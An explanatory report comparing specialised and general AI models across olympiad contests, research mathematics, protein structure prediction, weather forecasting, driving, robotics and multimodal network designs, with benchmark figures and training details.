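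The system generated up to 200 programs for a problem, submitted ten of them, and used the points they earned to guide the next batch. After four rounds, it generated 1,000 programs for a final round of ten submissions. The contest-specific changes to this procedure may have mattered little, since five later runs of the standard version averaged 521.72 and the best scored 545.8.

The main model was NVIDIA's general Nemotron 3 Ultra, further trained on solutions written by another general model, GLM-5.2. On the 2025 problems, with one attempt each, this training raised Nemotron's score from 45.5% of the points to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's 66.0%. For the contest, the team compressed the specialised model to run faster, which lowered its score to 52.8%. Nobody reported running GLM-5.2 through the same procedure, so the contest score is evidence for the procedure and the processors more than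 for the specialised training.

General models also did at least as well on the 2026 problems within weeks. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes software that makes a model solve a problem, then review and revise its work. With it, Kimi K3, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, earned full marks on the 2026 IOI.

### The mathematical olympiad

In 2024 Google DeepMind ran two specialised systems on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which are worth seven points each. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. AlphaProof had learned by trying to prove a huge number of statements in Lean and being rewarded when the checker accepted a proof. DeepMind's game-playing programs use the same approach.

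Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal (Google DeepMind, 2025). People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems worked on them for two to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

General models overtook them within a year:

| Year | System | Kind | Score out of 42 | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
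| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | specialised | 28 | mathematicians, by the contest's rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | general, with extra mathematical preparation | 35 | official |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | general | 35 | three former medallists per problem |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | probably general | 42 | official |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | general | 42 | unofficial |
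| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | general | 40 | unofficial |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | specialised from a general model | 30 | official |

Both 2025 models read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limit. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) presented the results as a sign of how far general-purpose models had come. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, whom Willison also quotes, stressed that the company had not used a narrow, task-specific method. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, members of the team say they wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. Google's entry was slightly more specialised, because the company had given that version of Gemini additional training on theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions to consult, and some general hints about olympiad problems.

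In 2026, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), got full marks at the maths Olympiad. The company submitted the model's proofs to the organisers for grading, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes the model as the lightest of a family of models for different uses, which suggests it is a general model. The scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from *AutoFyn Technical Report* by Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026), who ran each model in its maker's own programming assistant, had a different frontier model audit the proofs, and asked three past medallists to review the audits.

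NVIDIA's entry is the clearest case of specialisation that year. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two olympiad versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra. One was trained on about 415,000 examples of writing, checking and repairing proofs, and the other by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems. The two olympiad versions and the unmodified general version proposed proofs, and the olympiad versions judged them. The system solved four problems completely and earned one point on each of the others, which put its score just above the gold threshold of 29.

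The result does not show how much the olympiad training contributed, because the general version took part in the same search. The training was useful in at least one way, though, because in earlier trials a second version of the model solved problems that the first could not, whereas doubling the first version's attempts added little. The specialised entry still scored 10 to 12 points below the best general models, which had a stronger base.

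General models also do well at formal proof, which AlphaProof was built for. PutnamBench is a set of 672 problems from an American university contest, written in formal languages such as Lean. General models solved all 672 using the software from *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, and the Lean checker confirmed every proof. The olympiad no longer separates the best systems. The investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, a mathematics-only start-up, and all four scored 42, which is full marks.

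### Research mathematics in 2026

A contest problem has a known solution that a clever teenager can find in a few hours. Research problems give specialised systems more room to show an advantage because there is no maximum score. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists the year's main results, and the table gives the kind of model behind each.

| Month | Result | System | Kind of model |
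|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | internal OpenAI model | general, according to OpenAI |
| July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Claude Fable 5 | general |
| August | Hadamard matrices for all twelve missing orders below 2000 | Claude, assisting three people | general |
| August | Ten open problems, including the existence of a non-sofic group | OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased | general |
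| August | A complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | internal version of Claude | general, as far as its maker has described it |
| September | Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force, that break down in finite time | many OpenAI agents | model not named |
| October | 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems | internal OpenAI model | training not described |
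| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | general |

The unit distance conjecture concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI stated that the model that disproved it was a general-purpose reasoning model, which had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes a model trained for general reasoning. There is no such statement for the September and October results, so they can't count as evidence for either specialised or general models.

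The model is general in the sense that it can also write software and summarise contracts. Developers train frontier models on a great deal of mathematics, as one would expect from Ng's account of piecemeal improvement, and OpenAI's statement does not rule that out. But the table contradicts the idea that a separate mathematical model was necessary.

Specialised work has moved from the model to the software around it. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their current research as a test called First Proof. A majority of the assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, while experts judged about five from an internal OpenAI model to be correct. A difference of one lemma in ten is too small to favour either approach.

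Liu's own comparisons point more strongly towards specialised software. Liu and collaborators built Pharos, which organises many copies of a general model like a research group, with a shared record of facts and of approaches tried. GPT-6 Astra, even with an expert's guidance, did not find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a theorem in algebraic geometry. Pharos, running the same model, found one in 20 hours without help. In another case, three general systems found no error in a number theory paper after 12 rounds of review, but the team's checking software, running an older general model, found one. Liu selected these cases and helped build the winning systems, so the results show what such software can do at its best but not how often it helps.

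Specialised formal systems also remained useful for checking proofs. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several of Erdős's lesser problems, and Aristotle, a specialised Lean system from the company Harmonic, translated them into a form that a computer could verify.

### Jev

TypeSafe AI's model Jev covers subjects as broad as a general model's, but its output is specialised. Given a question and a list of options, it returns a probability for each option and writes no text. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (Li, Chang and colleagues, October 2026) compared Jev with 19 language models on 13 multiple-choice tests. Six of the 19 were recent frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

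Jev scored above the frontier median on three tests. It was 1.9 points ahead on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of academic questions, 2.1 ahead on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and about 4.5 ahead on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. It scored higher than every other model on the first two. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, it was 17.7 points below the median and behind all 19 other models. Mistral-7B, a small model from an earlier generation, scored 76.7% to Jev's 75.0%.

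Li and colleagues' explanation is plausible. A word problem needs several calculations, each building on the last. A language model can write them out, but Jev has to pick an option directly. Arithmetic is among the known weaknesses that Jev's developer lists, and Jev's gap to the frontier median also grew from 1.2 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, to 5.8 on a version that requires more reasoning.

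The evidence for Jev's wins is weaker than the evidence for its defeat. On ARC-Challenge it beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by 97.6% to 97.5%, a difference of about one question, and Li and colleagues ran each model only once. Some of the frontier scores also look wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.2% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, while the much older GPT-4o scored 87.1%. A new frontier model is unlikely to have lost that much common sense, so the prompt, the settings or the extraction of answers may have lowered its score. Most of the older models' scores came from other publications with different test conditions. The study is good evidence that a model without written reasoning can match frontier models on questions of knowledge, but weak evidence that it can beat them.

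### How long a lead lasts

A simple calculation shows why a test on a single day can favour a specialised system when the trend over several years favours general models. Suppose general models gain *r* points a month on some test, and specialising the latest one adds *g* points but takes *L* months. On the day it appears, the specialised system leads the newest general model by

*g* − *rL*

points, and the lead shrinks by *r* every month after that. If *r* is 1, *g* is 10 and *L* is 3, the specialist starts seven points ahead and is level after seven months. Someone who compares them in the first month will correctly report that the specialist is better. Someone who draws a chart over two years will correctly report that the general model overtook it.

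The specialist's owner can avoid this by repeating the work on each new base model. With *T* months between versions, the specialist stays ahead as long as *g* is greater than *r*(*L* + *T*). In the example, a new version every six months would keep it between one and seven points ahead, but nearly all its improvement over the years would come from the general models it is built on.

The calculation treats *g* as fixed, but the evidence suggests that it often shrinks as base models improve. Hasan and colleagues tested models on the 2026 olympiad using their own problem-solving software instead of each maker's programming assistant. The software added 11.3 points to GLM-5.2, 6.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, 2.0 to GPT-5.6 Sol and nothing to Claude Fable 5, which already had full marks. The maximum score of 42 explains part of the decline in gains, and the same kind of software still helped GPT-6 Astra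 on Liu's harder problems.

Ficek and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming. Training on worked solutions raised a small Nemotron model's score on the 2025 IOI by 25 points and a large one's by 5.2. The large model also had less of that training, and its gain rose to 13.9 points when the solutions came from a better teacher model. It still scored higher than the small model after training, and the researchers conclude that a little specialisation of a strong base model can beat a lot of specialisation of a weak one.

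Some leads have lasted longer because general progress does little to reduce them. The program trained on loan agreements stayed ahead of GPT-4 because it had learned how one set of documents was labelled, which a model cannot learn from general text. The legal products stayed ahead in their citations because they had better collections of sources. A better general model would not gain access to a private collection, though its maker could buy access. In chess, the specialised network in Princeton's Queen remained far stronger than the language model attached to it because it was trained only for chess, on an enormous number of games. AlphaFold has held its position in protein structure for a similar reason, as its network was designed for a kind of data that general language models were not built to handle.

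## Specialised systems for proteins, weather, driving and robots

Specialised models predict protein structure far better than general ones. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually hundreds of them, and their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in *Calpha*. They gave four frontier chat models the sequences of 180 proteins or parts of proteins and asked for the position of every amino acid, without tools. They scored the answers by TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match. Two structures that score above about 0.5 usually have the same overall shape.

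| Model | Kind | Structures from 2023–24 | Contest proteins | Structures from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | general | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | general | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | general | 0.197 | 0.187 | 0.162 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | general | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.147 |
| Random walk | chance | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| ESMFold | specialised | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |

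The chat models did little better than a random walk, a chain of points in which each step goes in a random direction. The test was harsh because they had to write out hundreds of coordinates in reply to one fixed prompt, without running any code. Still, their training has evidently not taught them to predict how proteins fold.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, describe how it works:

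1. The user enters the sequences of the proteins, DNA or RNA, and a text formula for any small molecule, such as a possible drug. The software then searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up. If two positions tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein.
2. The network treats each amino acid, and each atom of a small molecule, as a token. It keeps 128 numbers for every pair of tokens, which describe how the two relate. A complex of 600 tokens has 360,000 pairs and so needs about 46 million numbers, which 48 blocks of layers refine in turn.
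3. A diffusion model starts from random atom positions and removes the noise in repeated steps, using the pair information as a guide. In training, it learned to recover true positions after the researchers had added noise to them. A little noise taught it local chemistry, and a lot of noise taught it overall shape.
4. The output is a position for every atom, with estimates of how reliable each part is. The software normally produces 25 candidates and keeps the one with the best estimate.

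Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 proteins with a small molecule attached, all from 2021 or later, using a version trained on data up to 2019. A prediction counted as correct if the molecule's atoms were, on average, within 0.2 nanometres of their measured positions. AlphaFold 3 easily beat Vina, a standard program for this job, even though Vina was given information from the measured structure that a chemist would not have for a new problem. AlphaFold 3 also beat the specialised tool for proteins bound to DNA or RNA. On ten RNA structures from a contest, it beat the best automatic entry but not the best entry with help from human experts.

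An AlphaFold 3 prediction takes minutes on a desktop computer. In UCSF's *Speeding up AlphaFold 3 MSA calculation*, the database search for a protein of 602 amino acids with two drug molecules took 293 seconds from a fast disk, and the network took 65 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Perry, Kim and Romero, in *AlphaFast*, moved the search to graphics processors and cut the cost to as little as $0.035 per prediction.

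In 4.4% of the small-molecule tests, AlphaFold 3 built a molecule with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. It also predicts a single still shape, although many proteins move. Cereblon, for example, is open on its own and closed when a drug binds to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases.

In February, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another specialised system, a drug design engine called IsoDDE. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*, the company reports twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on proteins and small molecules that differ greatly from the training data.

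AlphaFold 3 also partly supports the case for general models, because it is the general model of its own field. Most of the tools it beat handled one type of molecule or interaction each. Its tasks did compete during training. Some abilities peaked early and began to decline while others were still improving, so the researchers changed how often each kind of example appeared. The single model still did better than the specialists in all but one category.

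AlphaFold 3 also has less built-in knowledge of geometry than its predecessor. AlphaFold 2 treated each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and its training penalised chemically impossible structures. Abramson and colleagues dropped both features, along with any rule that rotating a molecule leaves its shape unchanged. This fits the distinction Goldfeder and colleagues drew between knowledge of a field and focus on it.

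### Forecasting the weather

Traditional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve the equations of physics for the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's FGN, the basis of its WeatherNext 2 service, instead learned from past weather. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, explain the procedure:

1. The model receives two descriptions of the global atmosphere, six hours apart. Each has 84 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, for about a million points on the globe. That makes about 87 million numbers.
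2. The network transfers these numbers to a mesh of points spread evenly over a sphere, passes information between the points through 24 layers, and transfers the result back.
3. Thirty-two random numbers adjust the calculation everywhere at once, so each run gives a different forecast that still hangs together across the map.
4. The output is the weather six hours later, which becomes part of the next input. After 60 rounds the forecast covers 15 days.

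Alet and colleagues run the model 56 times to get a range of possible outcomes, using four separately trained copies. The training score rewards a realistic range. For each quantity, the model makes two forecasts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and training compares them with the actual value *y*:

score = (|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) / 2 − |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / 2.

A lower score is better. If the forecasts are 18 and 22 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 25, the average error is 5 and half the distance between the forecasts is 2, so the score is 5 minus 2, or 3. Two identical forecasts of 20 would score 5. Over many cases, the score is lowest when the spread of the forecasts matches the real uncertainty.

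DeepMind's weather model FGN did better than its predecessor, GenCast, on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and time that the researchers tested, by 6.5% on average. GenCast had already beaten the best physics-based system. FGN produces one 15-day forecast in just under a minute on a single Google AI chip, but training took 490 chip-days for each of the model's four copies.

Weather agencies have adopted the approach. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics model in February 2025, and estimated that an AIFS forecast takes about 1,000 times less energy (ECMWF, 2025). The AI model's errors are 5% to 15% lower than the physics model's for most variables, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026). For tropical cyclones, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its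 three-day forecasts are now as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and equates this with about a decade of progress.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that AI models trained on past weather can still forecast record-breaking heat well, though it warns that some of their scores are probably too favourable because of the data used to check them.

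The AI weather models still depend on physics-based ones. FGN trains mainly on a historical record that a physics model reconstructed from observations, and each forecast starts from conditions that a physics-based system prepared. WeatherNext 3, which Google released in August 2026, reduces this dependence by using live satellite observations directly and training on weather station measurements.

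Language models have had little success with the forecasts themselves. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, concludes that no language-model agent matches the specialised systems in numerical prediction. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Forced Outage Risk Prediction* (2026) tested predictions of unplanned power cuts, in which weather plays a large part. Small conventional machine-learning programs beat every language model on the main accuracy score in every setting. The language models appeared to rely on current conditions and gained little when the researchers gave them a weather forecast.

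Language models can explain forecasts. In *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write the discussions that American forecasters publish, using data from WeatherNext 2. Reinforcement learning raised its score for faithfulness to the data from 0.881 to 0.940. The remaining errors matter because readers may act on an invented wind speed.

### General models of a single science

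Several models, including AlphaFold 3, are broad within one science. ESM3 covers protein sequences, structures and functions (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, learned from the DNA of organisms across all the main branches of life by predicting the next letter, much as a language model predicts the next word. Microsoft's Aurora learned from many kinds of weather and climate data, and its developers then fine-tuned it for separate tasks such as forecasting air quality, ocean waves and cyclone paths.

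These models are built by fine-tuning a base model, and they benefit from transfer between related tasks. They support the argument for broad training within a field, but there is little evidence of transfer between fields. A model of genomes might learn something useful from protein structures, but there is much less reason to expect it to learn anything from ocean waves.

### Teaching a language model to fold proteins

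Two research groups have tried to adapt a general model to predict protein structures. Lu, Bau and Jin (*RumiFold*, 2026) started with Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and used low-rank adaptation to train about 700 million added parameters on about 1.6 million structures. A specialised protein model first converts each amino acid into a list of numbers. Qwen's layers then process the whole chain twice, and a final layer with only about 45,000 parameters outputs the positions.

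RumiFold scored 0.840 on 334 proteins, while SimpleFold, a dedicated folding model with about 700 million parameters, scored 0.832. SimpleFold scored higher on two other sets of proteins, whose close relatives the researchers had kept out of the training data. Lu and colleagues also report that Qwen's training on text helped, because versions with shuffled or random parameters predicted structures less accurately. But the base model's parameters were frozen in every version, which puts a random network at an unusual disadvantage.

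The more interesting hope is that a model that can both predict protein structures and read text would understand proteins better. RumiFold scored 0.683 at predicting what proteins do, compared with 0.666 for the best earlier system. This advantage disappeared on proteins less than 50% identical to any in the training set, where understanding would matter most. RumiFold scored 0.508 on those, and the earlier system scored 0.511.

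Liu and colleagues built Calpha, which passes information from a specialised protein model through the language model Qwen3.5-9B to a specialised structure model. In their comparisons, going through the language model never produced more accurate structures than connecting the two specialised models directly. Training on proteins also cut Qwen's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.4% to 70.3%. Lu and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into RumiFold's training to prevent that kind of loss.

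Both systems are well behind the best specialised models. On the same 334 proteins, Calpha scored 0.808, while OpenDDE, an open model for proteins and the molecules around them, scored 0.938 when it could use related sequences from other organisms and 0.438 when it could not. Much of the lead therefore comes from searching a database for those sequences, which a general model could also do.

### General models that run the specialised ones

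For most purposes, a general model can use specialised models to fold proteins instead of folding them itself. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models designed small proteins that bind to chosen targets, an early step in developing some drugs. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should attach, ran publicly available design and folding models, compared the results and picked 30 designs per target. Two outside companies then made the proteins and tested them in the laboratory.

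Claude found working binders for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22.6% and 35.1% of the designs worked, depending on the model and the setup, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical. Adaptyv Bio, one of the testing companies, judged Claude at least as good as experts at operating these tools. All 90 designs for the remaining target, maltose-binding protein, failed because its smooth surface offers little to hold on to. Anthropic could not explain why the weaker model, Opus 4.8, succeeded on a target where Mythos Preview failed.

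The comparison with typical campaigns is uneven because Claude could use up to 2,500 hours of an NVIDIA H100 processor per target, or about 83 hours per design, when it worked on one target at a time. No human team had the same budget for the same targets. The prompt also contained about 30,000 tokens of guidance on protein design, although it did not tell Claude where the binder should attach or which sequences to try (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*). The experiment therefore shows that a general model can do much of the specialist's work when given the specialist's tools and written advice.

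Frontier companies now sell products that follow this pattern. Anthropic's Claude Science is a research workbench that can connect to a laboratory's own models and data, according to the company's *Claude Science AI workbench*. OpenAI has gone further by building a reasoning model for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind, which it offers to approved organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes an add-on that links the model to more than 50 databases and biology tools. These include AlphaFold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. The add-on also works with OpenAI's ordinary models, so buyers can use the tools without the specialised model.

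Google DeepMind has also moved towards general systems. In 2026 it broke up the AlphaFold team and moved many of its members to projects built around Gemini. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* quotes its research vice president, Pushmeet Kohli, telling the Financial Times that "the strategy has evolved." The company used to build a team around each great scientific problem, and now it also builds general systems to assist scientists.

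Scientists interviewed for Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* mostly thought that the team had finished its job, though critics of specialised models could read its breakup as a retreat. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" asked Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard. John Moult, who co-founded the field's main contest, said that how proteins move and how molecules bind remain difficult problems, and that groups outside DeepMind are working on them.

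### Driving

Driving and robot control are harder to delegate to a separate tool, because the system has to sense, decide and move many times a second. In these fields, developers have put general models inside the controller.

In 2024 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, tried the most direct way of applying a general model to driving with a research system called EMMA. Built on Gemini, it took in camera images and a route instruction and wrote the car's future path as coordinates in text. Training it to plan paths, detect objects and map the road together improved its performance on all three tasks. However, EMMA could process only a few images at a time, did not use the car's laser and radar sensors, and needed a lot of computation.

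In December 2025, Waymo described a driving system that compromises between specialised and general approaches. One part combines sensor data and reacts quickly, while a vision-language model, trained with Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Waymo then uses large models to train smaller ones that can run in the car.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. But Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides that month after several cars entered a construction closure, the kind of unusual situation that general knowledge should help with. These reports don't show how much Gemini contributes, because Waymo has not published crash figures for its cars without it.

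### Robots

OpenVLA, a robot controller from 2024, is a simple example of how a general model can learn to move things. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes it as a combination of the language model Llama 2 and two image networks. At each step, a robot arm needs seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA's developers divided the range of each number into 256 intervals and gave each interval a token. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way, one interval is about 0.4 millimetres. The model takes a camera image and an instruction, and predicts the seven tokens one after another, as it would predict words. It learned to do this from nearly a million recorded robot demonstrations.

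OpenVLA's developers compared it with Diffusion Policy, a method that learns a task from scratch. After fine-tuning on the new tasks, OpenVLA beat Diffusion Policy by 20.4%, and it did especially well when there were several objects and the robot had to work out which one the instruction meant. Diffusion Policy did as well or better on narrow tasks with a single instruction. OpenVLA's general pretraining helped the robot more with understanding instructions than with carrying them out.

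Later designs separate the two abilities. In π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, a general vision-language model interprets the scene, and a separate network called an action expert turns random noise into a smooth series of movements. Other developers start from video generators, hoping that a model that can predict the next frame has learned how objects move.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the action part needs training of its own. *APT* (2026) first trained it on images and movements without any language and added instructions only afterwards, which made the robot better at following new ones. *LA4VLA* (2026) instead started with instructions and movements and hid the images. Robots prepared this way succeeded more often than robots that had no such preparation or had practised with images from the start. Every version was built on the same general model with 1 billion parameters,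 so the results do not show how the robots would have performed without it.

### What protects a specialist

Working with data other than text does little by itself to protect specialised systems from general models, which have entered driving and robotics even though cameras produce no text. Built-in geometry also matters less than it once seemed to. AlphaFold 3 dropped much of it, and *FourCastNet 3* (2025), a weather model whose design reflects the geometry of the globe, beat the physics-based system by about the same margin as GenCast did.

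Specialised systems are best protected from general models when their task has a fixed kind of answer that developers can check against measurements. Laboratories have published the structures of a great many proteins, and every weather forecast can be checked within days. Developers can spend years training a system to reduce the gap between its predictions and the measurements, without having to decide what a good answer is. The data for both tasks are public, so this protection owes little to secrecy.

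The same features make a specialist easy to use as a component. A general model can call a program that takes a protein sequence and returns a structure for less than four cents, so there is little reason to train a frontier model on folding, particularly if the training weakens its other abilities. General models are more likely to displace specialists where people can ask for anything in their own words or where the situation may be new. A robot that only pours corn into a pot does not need a general model, but a household robot has to recognise objects such as a colander.

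## How one network can handle text, images, sound and video

A general model can request a protein structure from another program and pass it on unchanged, but people use pictures and speech more interactively. They ask questions about a photograph, request a small change to it or interrupt a spoken answer, and it helps if the same model handles both the conversation and the picture or sound. This gives developers a reason to put several media into one network. The claim that video and other media will stay in separate models depends largely on the drawbacks of combining them.

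Developers use three main designs: a language model that calls a separate generator, a network that turns every medium into tokens, and a network that both predicts text and removes noise from images.

### A language model that calls a generator

In the simplest design, the language model never produces a picture itself:

1. The user asks for a picture, and the language model writes a detailed description of it.
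2. Software sends the description to an image generator, a separate model with its own parameters.
3. The generator returns the picture. If the language model can read images, it can inspect the result and ask for another.

A company can replace the language model or the generator whenever a better one appears, and training the generator cannot damage the language model. The weakness is that little information passes between them. If the generator receives only words, it has to invent whatever the description leaves out, so a request to change one button on a coat may change the whole coat. The parts are also hard to train together, as Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *UniG2U-Bench*, because a bad picture does not show which part was at fault. Some developers pass on more information by giving the generator the language model's internal numbers instead of words.

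### A network that turns every medium into tokens

Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, is an early example of a single network that both reads and produces text and images. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, rebuilt its recipe for a comparison, and their version worked like this:

1. An encoder network compresses a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 positions, with a short list of numbers at each position.
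2. Software replaces each list with the nearest entry in a fixed table of 16,384 entries, called a codebook. The entry's number becomes a token, so the picture is now a sequence of 1,024 tokens.
3. The language model trains on sequences that mix text and image tokens, and learns to predict the next token whatever its kind.
4. To draw, the model produces image tokens one after another, and a decoder network turns them back into pixels.

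Speech can also be turned into tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) used an encoder that turned each second of sound into 50 tokens from a codebook of 2,000.

Once a picture is a sequence of tokens, developers can process it with the network, training method and software that they already use for text. However, the conversion loses detail. Each token is one of 16,384 entries and takes 14 bits, so the picture's 1,024 tokens take 14,336 bits, compared with about 1.6 million for the original pixels. Much of the lost information is redundant, but the decoder cannot restore the rest.

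### A network that also removes noise

Most image generators use diffusion, the method by which AlphaFold 3 places atoms. It works with continuous numbers and needs no codebook. During training, software takes a number *x*₀ from a compressed picture and mixes it with random noise ε:

*x* = √*a* · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*) · ε.

The value of *a* runs from almost 1 (hardly any noise) down to almost 0 (nearly all noise). The network receives *x*, the noise level and usually a caption, and estimates ε. Its loss is the squared error of the estimate. Suppose *x*₀ is 2, the noise is −1 and *a* is 0.64. Then *x* = 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the network estimates the noise as −0.5, the loss is 0.25 and the implied value of *x*₀ is (1 + 0.3) / 0.8, or about 1.6. To turn pure noise into a new picture, the software has the network estimate the noise again at every step.

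Zhou and colleagues put this inside a language model. Their system, Transfusion, has a single main network that minimises

*L* = *L*_text + *k* · *L*_diffusion,

where *L*_text is the usual next-token loss, *L*_diffusion is the error in estimating noise, and *k* sets how much the pictures count. They chose *k* = 5 after preliminary trials. The model writes text one token at a time until it produces a marker that opens an image. The software then adds a block of noise to the sequence, the network cleans it in 250 steps, and the writing resumes. Text tokens can draw only on what came before them, but every patch of a picture can draw on every other patch. This matters a great deal. In the simplest version, removing it raised the FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 20.3 to 61.3.

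Transfusion outperformed the Chameleon recipe in every comparison when both had 7 billion parameters and the same amount of training data. Its FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, was 16.8 against Chameleon's 29.6, and it matched Chameleon's FID with about a thirty-fourth of the computation. It also answered 61.5% of questions correctly on a set of standard text tests, against 59.1% for Chameleon, though both systems treat text in the same way.

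Tests on smaller models showed what reduced text ability. A text-only model with 760 million parameters scored 53.7%. Adding image diffusion to the training, with the same amount of text, lowered the score to 51.7%. The Chameleon recipe lost 1.8 points from changes needed to keep training stable and another 3.0 from predicting image tokens. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Chameleon lost more because image tokens compete with words for the model's predictions, or because diffusion needs fewer parameters to model images.

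Diffusion also has a drawback, because the network must process the whole picture again at each step. Both designs remain in use. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) lists Emu3 and Chameleon as models that predict only tokens, and groups Show-o and Show-o2 with Transfusion. Companies treat their training recipes as trade secrets, so outsiders often can't tell which design a commercial product such as Google's Gemini Omni uses.

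### Whether other media harm text

Training a model on images as well as text can make it worse at text in two ways that are easy to confuse. Learning from images can interfere with learning from text, and if the developer keeps the total amount of training data fixed, the model also sees less text. If the developer instead keeps all the text and trains for longer, any harm comes from interference alone.

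Aghajanyan and colleagues made the first broad attempt to measure interference, with more than 250 training runs on text, images, speech, code and chemical formulas. For a model with *N* parameters trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, *D*₁ and *D*₂, they fitted the law

*L*(*N*, *D*₁, *D*₂) = ½[*L*(*N*, *D*₁) + *L*(*N*, *D*₂)] − *C* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*D*₁ + *D*₂)^β.

The first part is the average loss of two separate models. The constant *C* is the synergy, the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms are the competition, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. If *C* is 0.1 and the competition adds 0.2, mixing raises the average loss by 0.1. Once growth has halved the competition, mixing leaves the average loss unchanged, and further growth makes mixing better than training separately. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the break-even point the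 competition barrier.

For speech and text, the law predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, did cross it, but this tested the prediction on only one pair of media. The formula makes the optimistic conclusion almost automatic, because its synergy term, *C*, does not depend on size, as *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) observes. Any positive *C* therefore eventually outweighs the competition between media. Because the law averages the two losses, better results in speech could also hide worse results in text.

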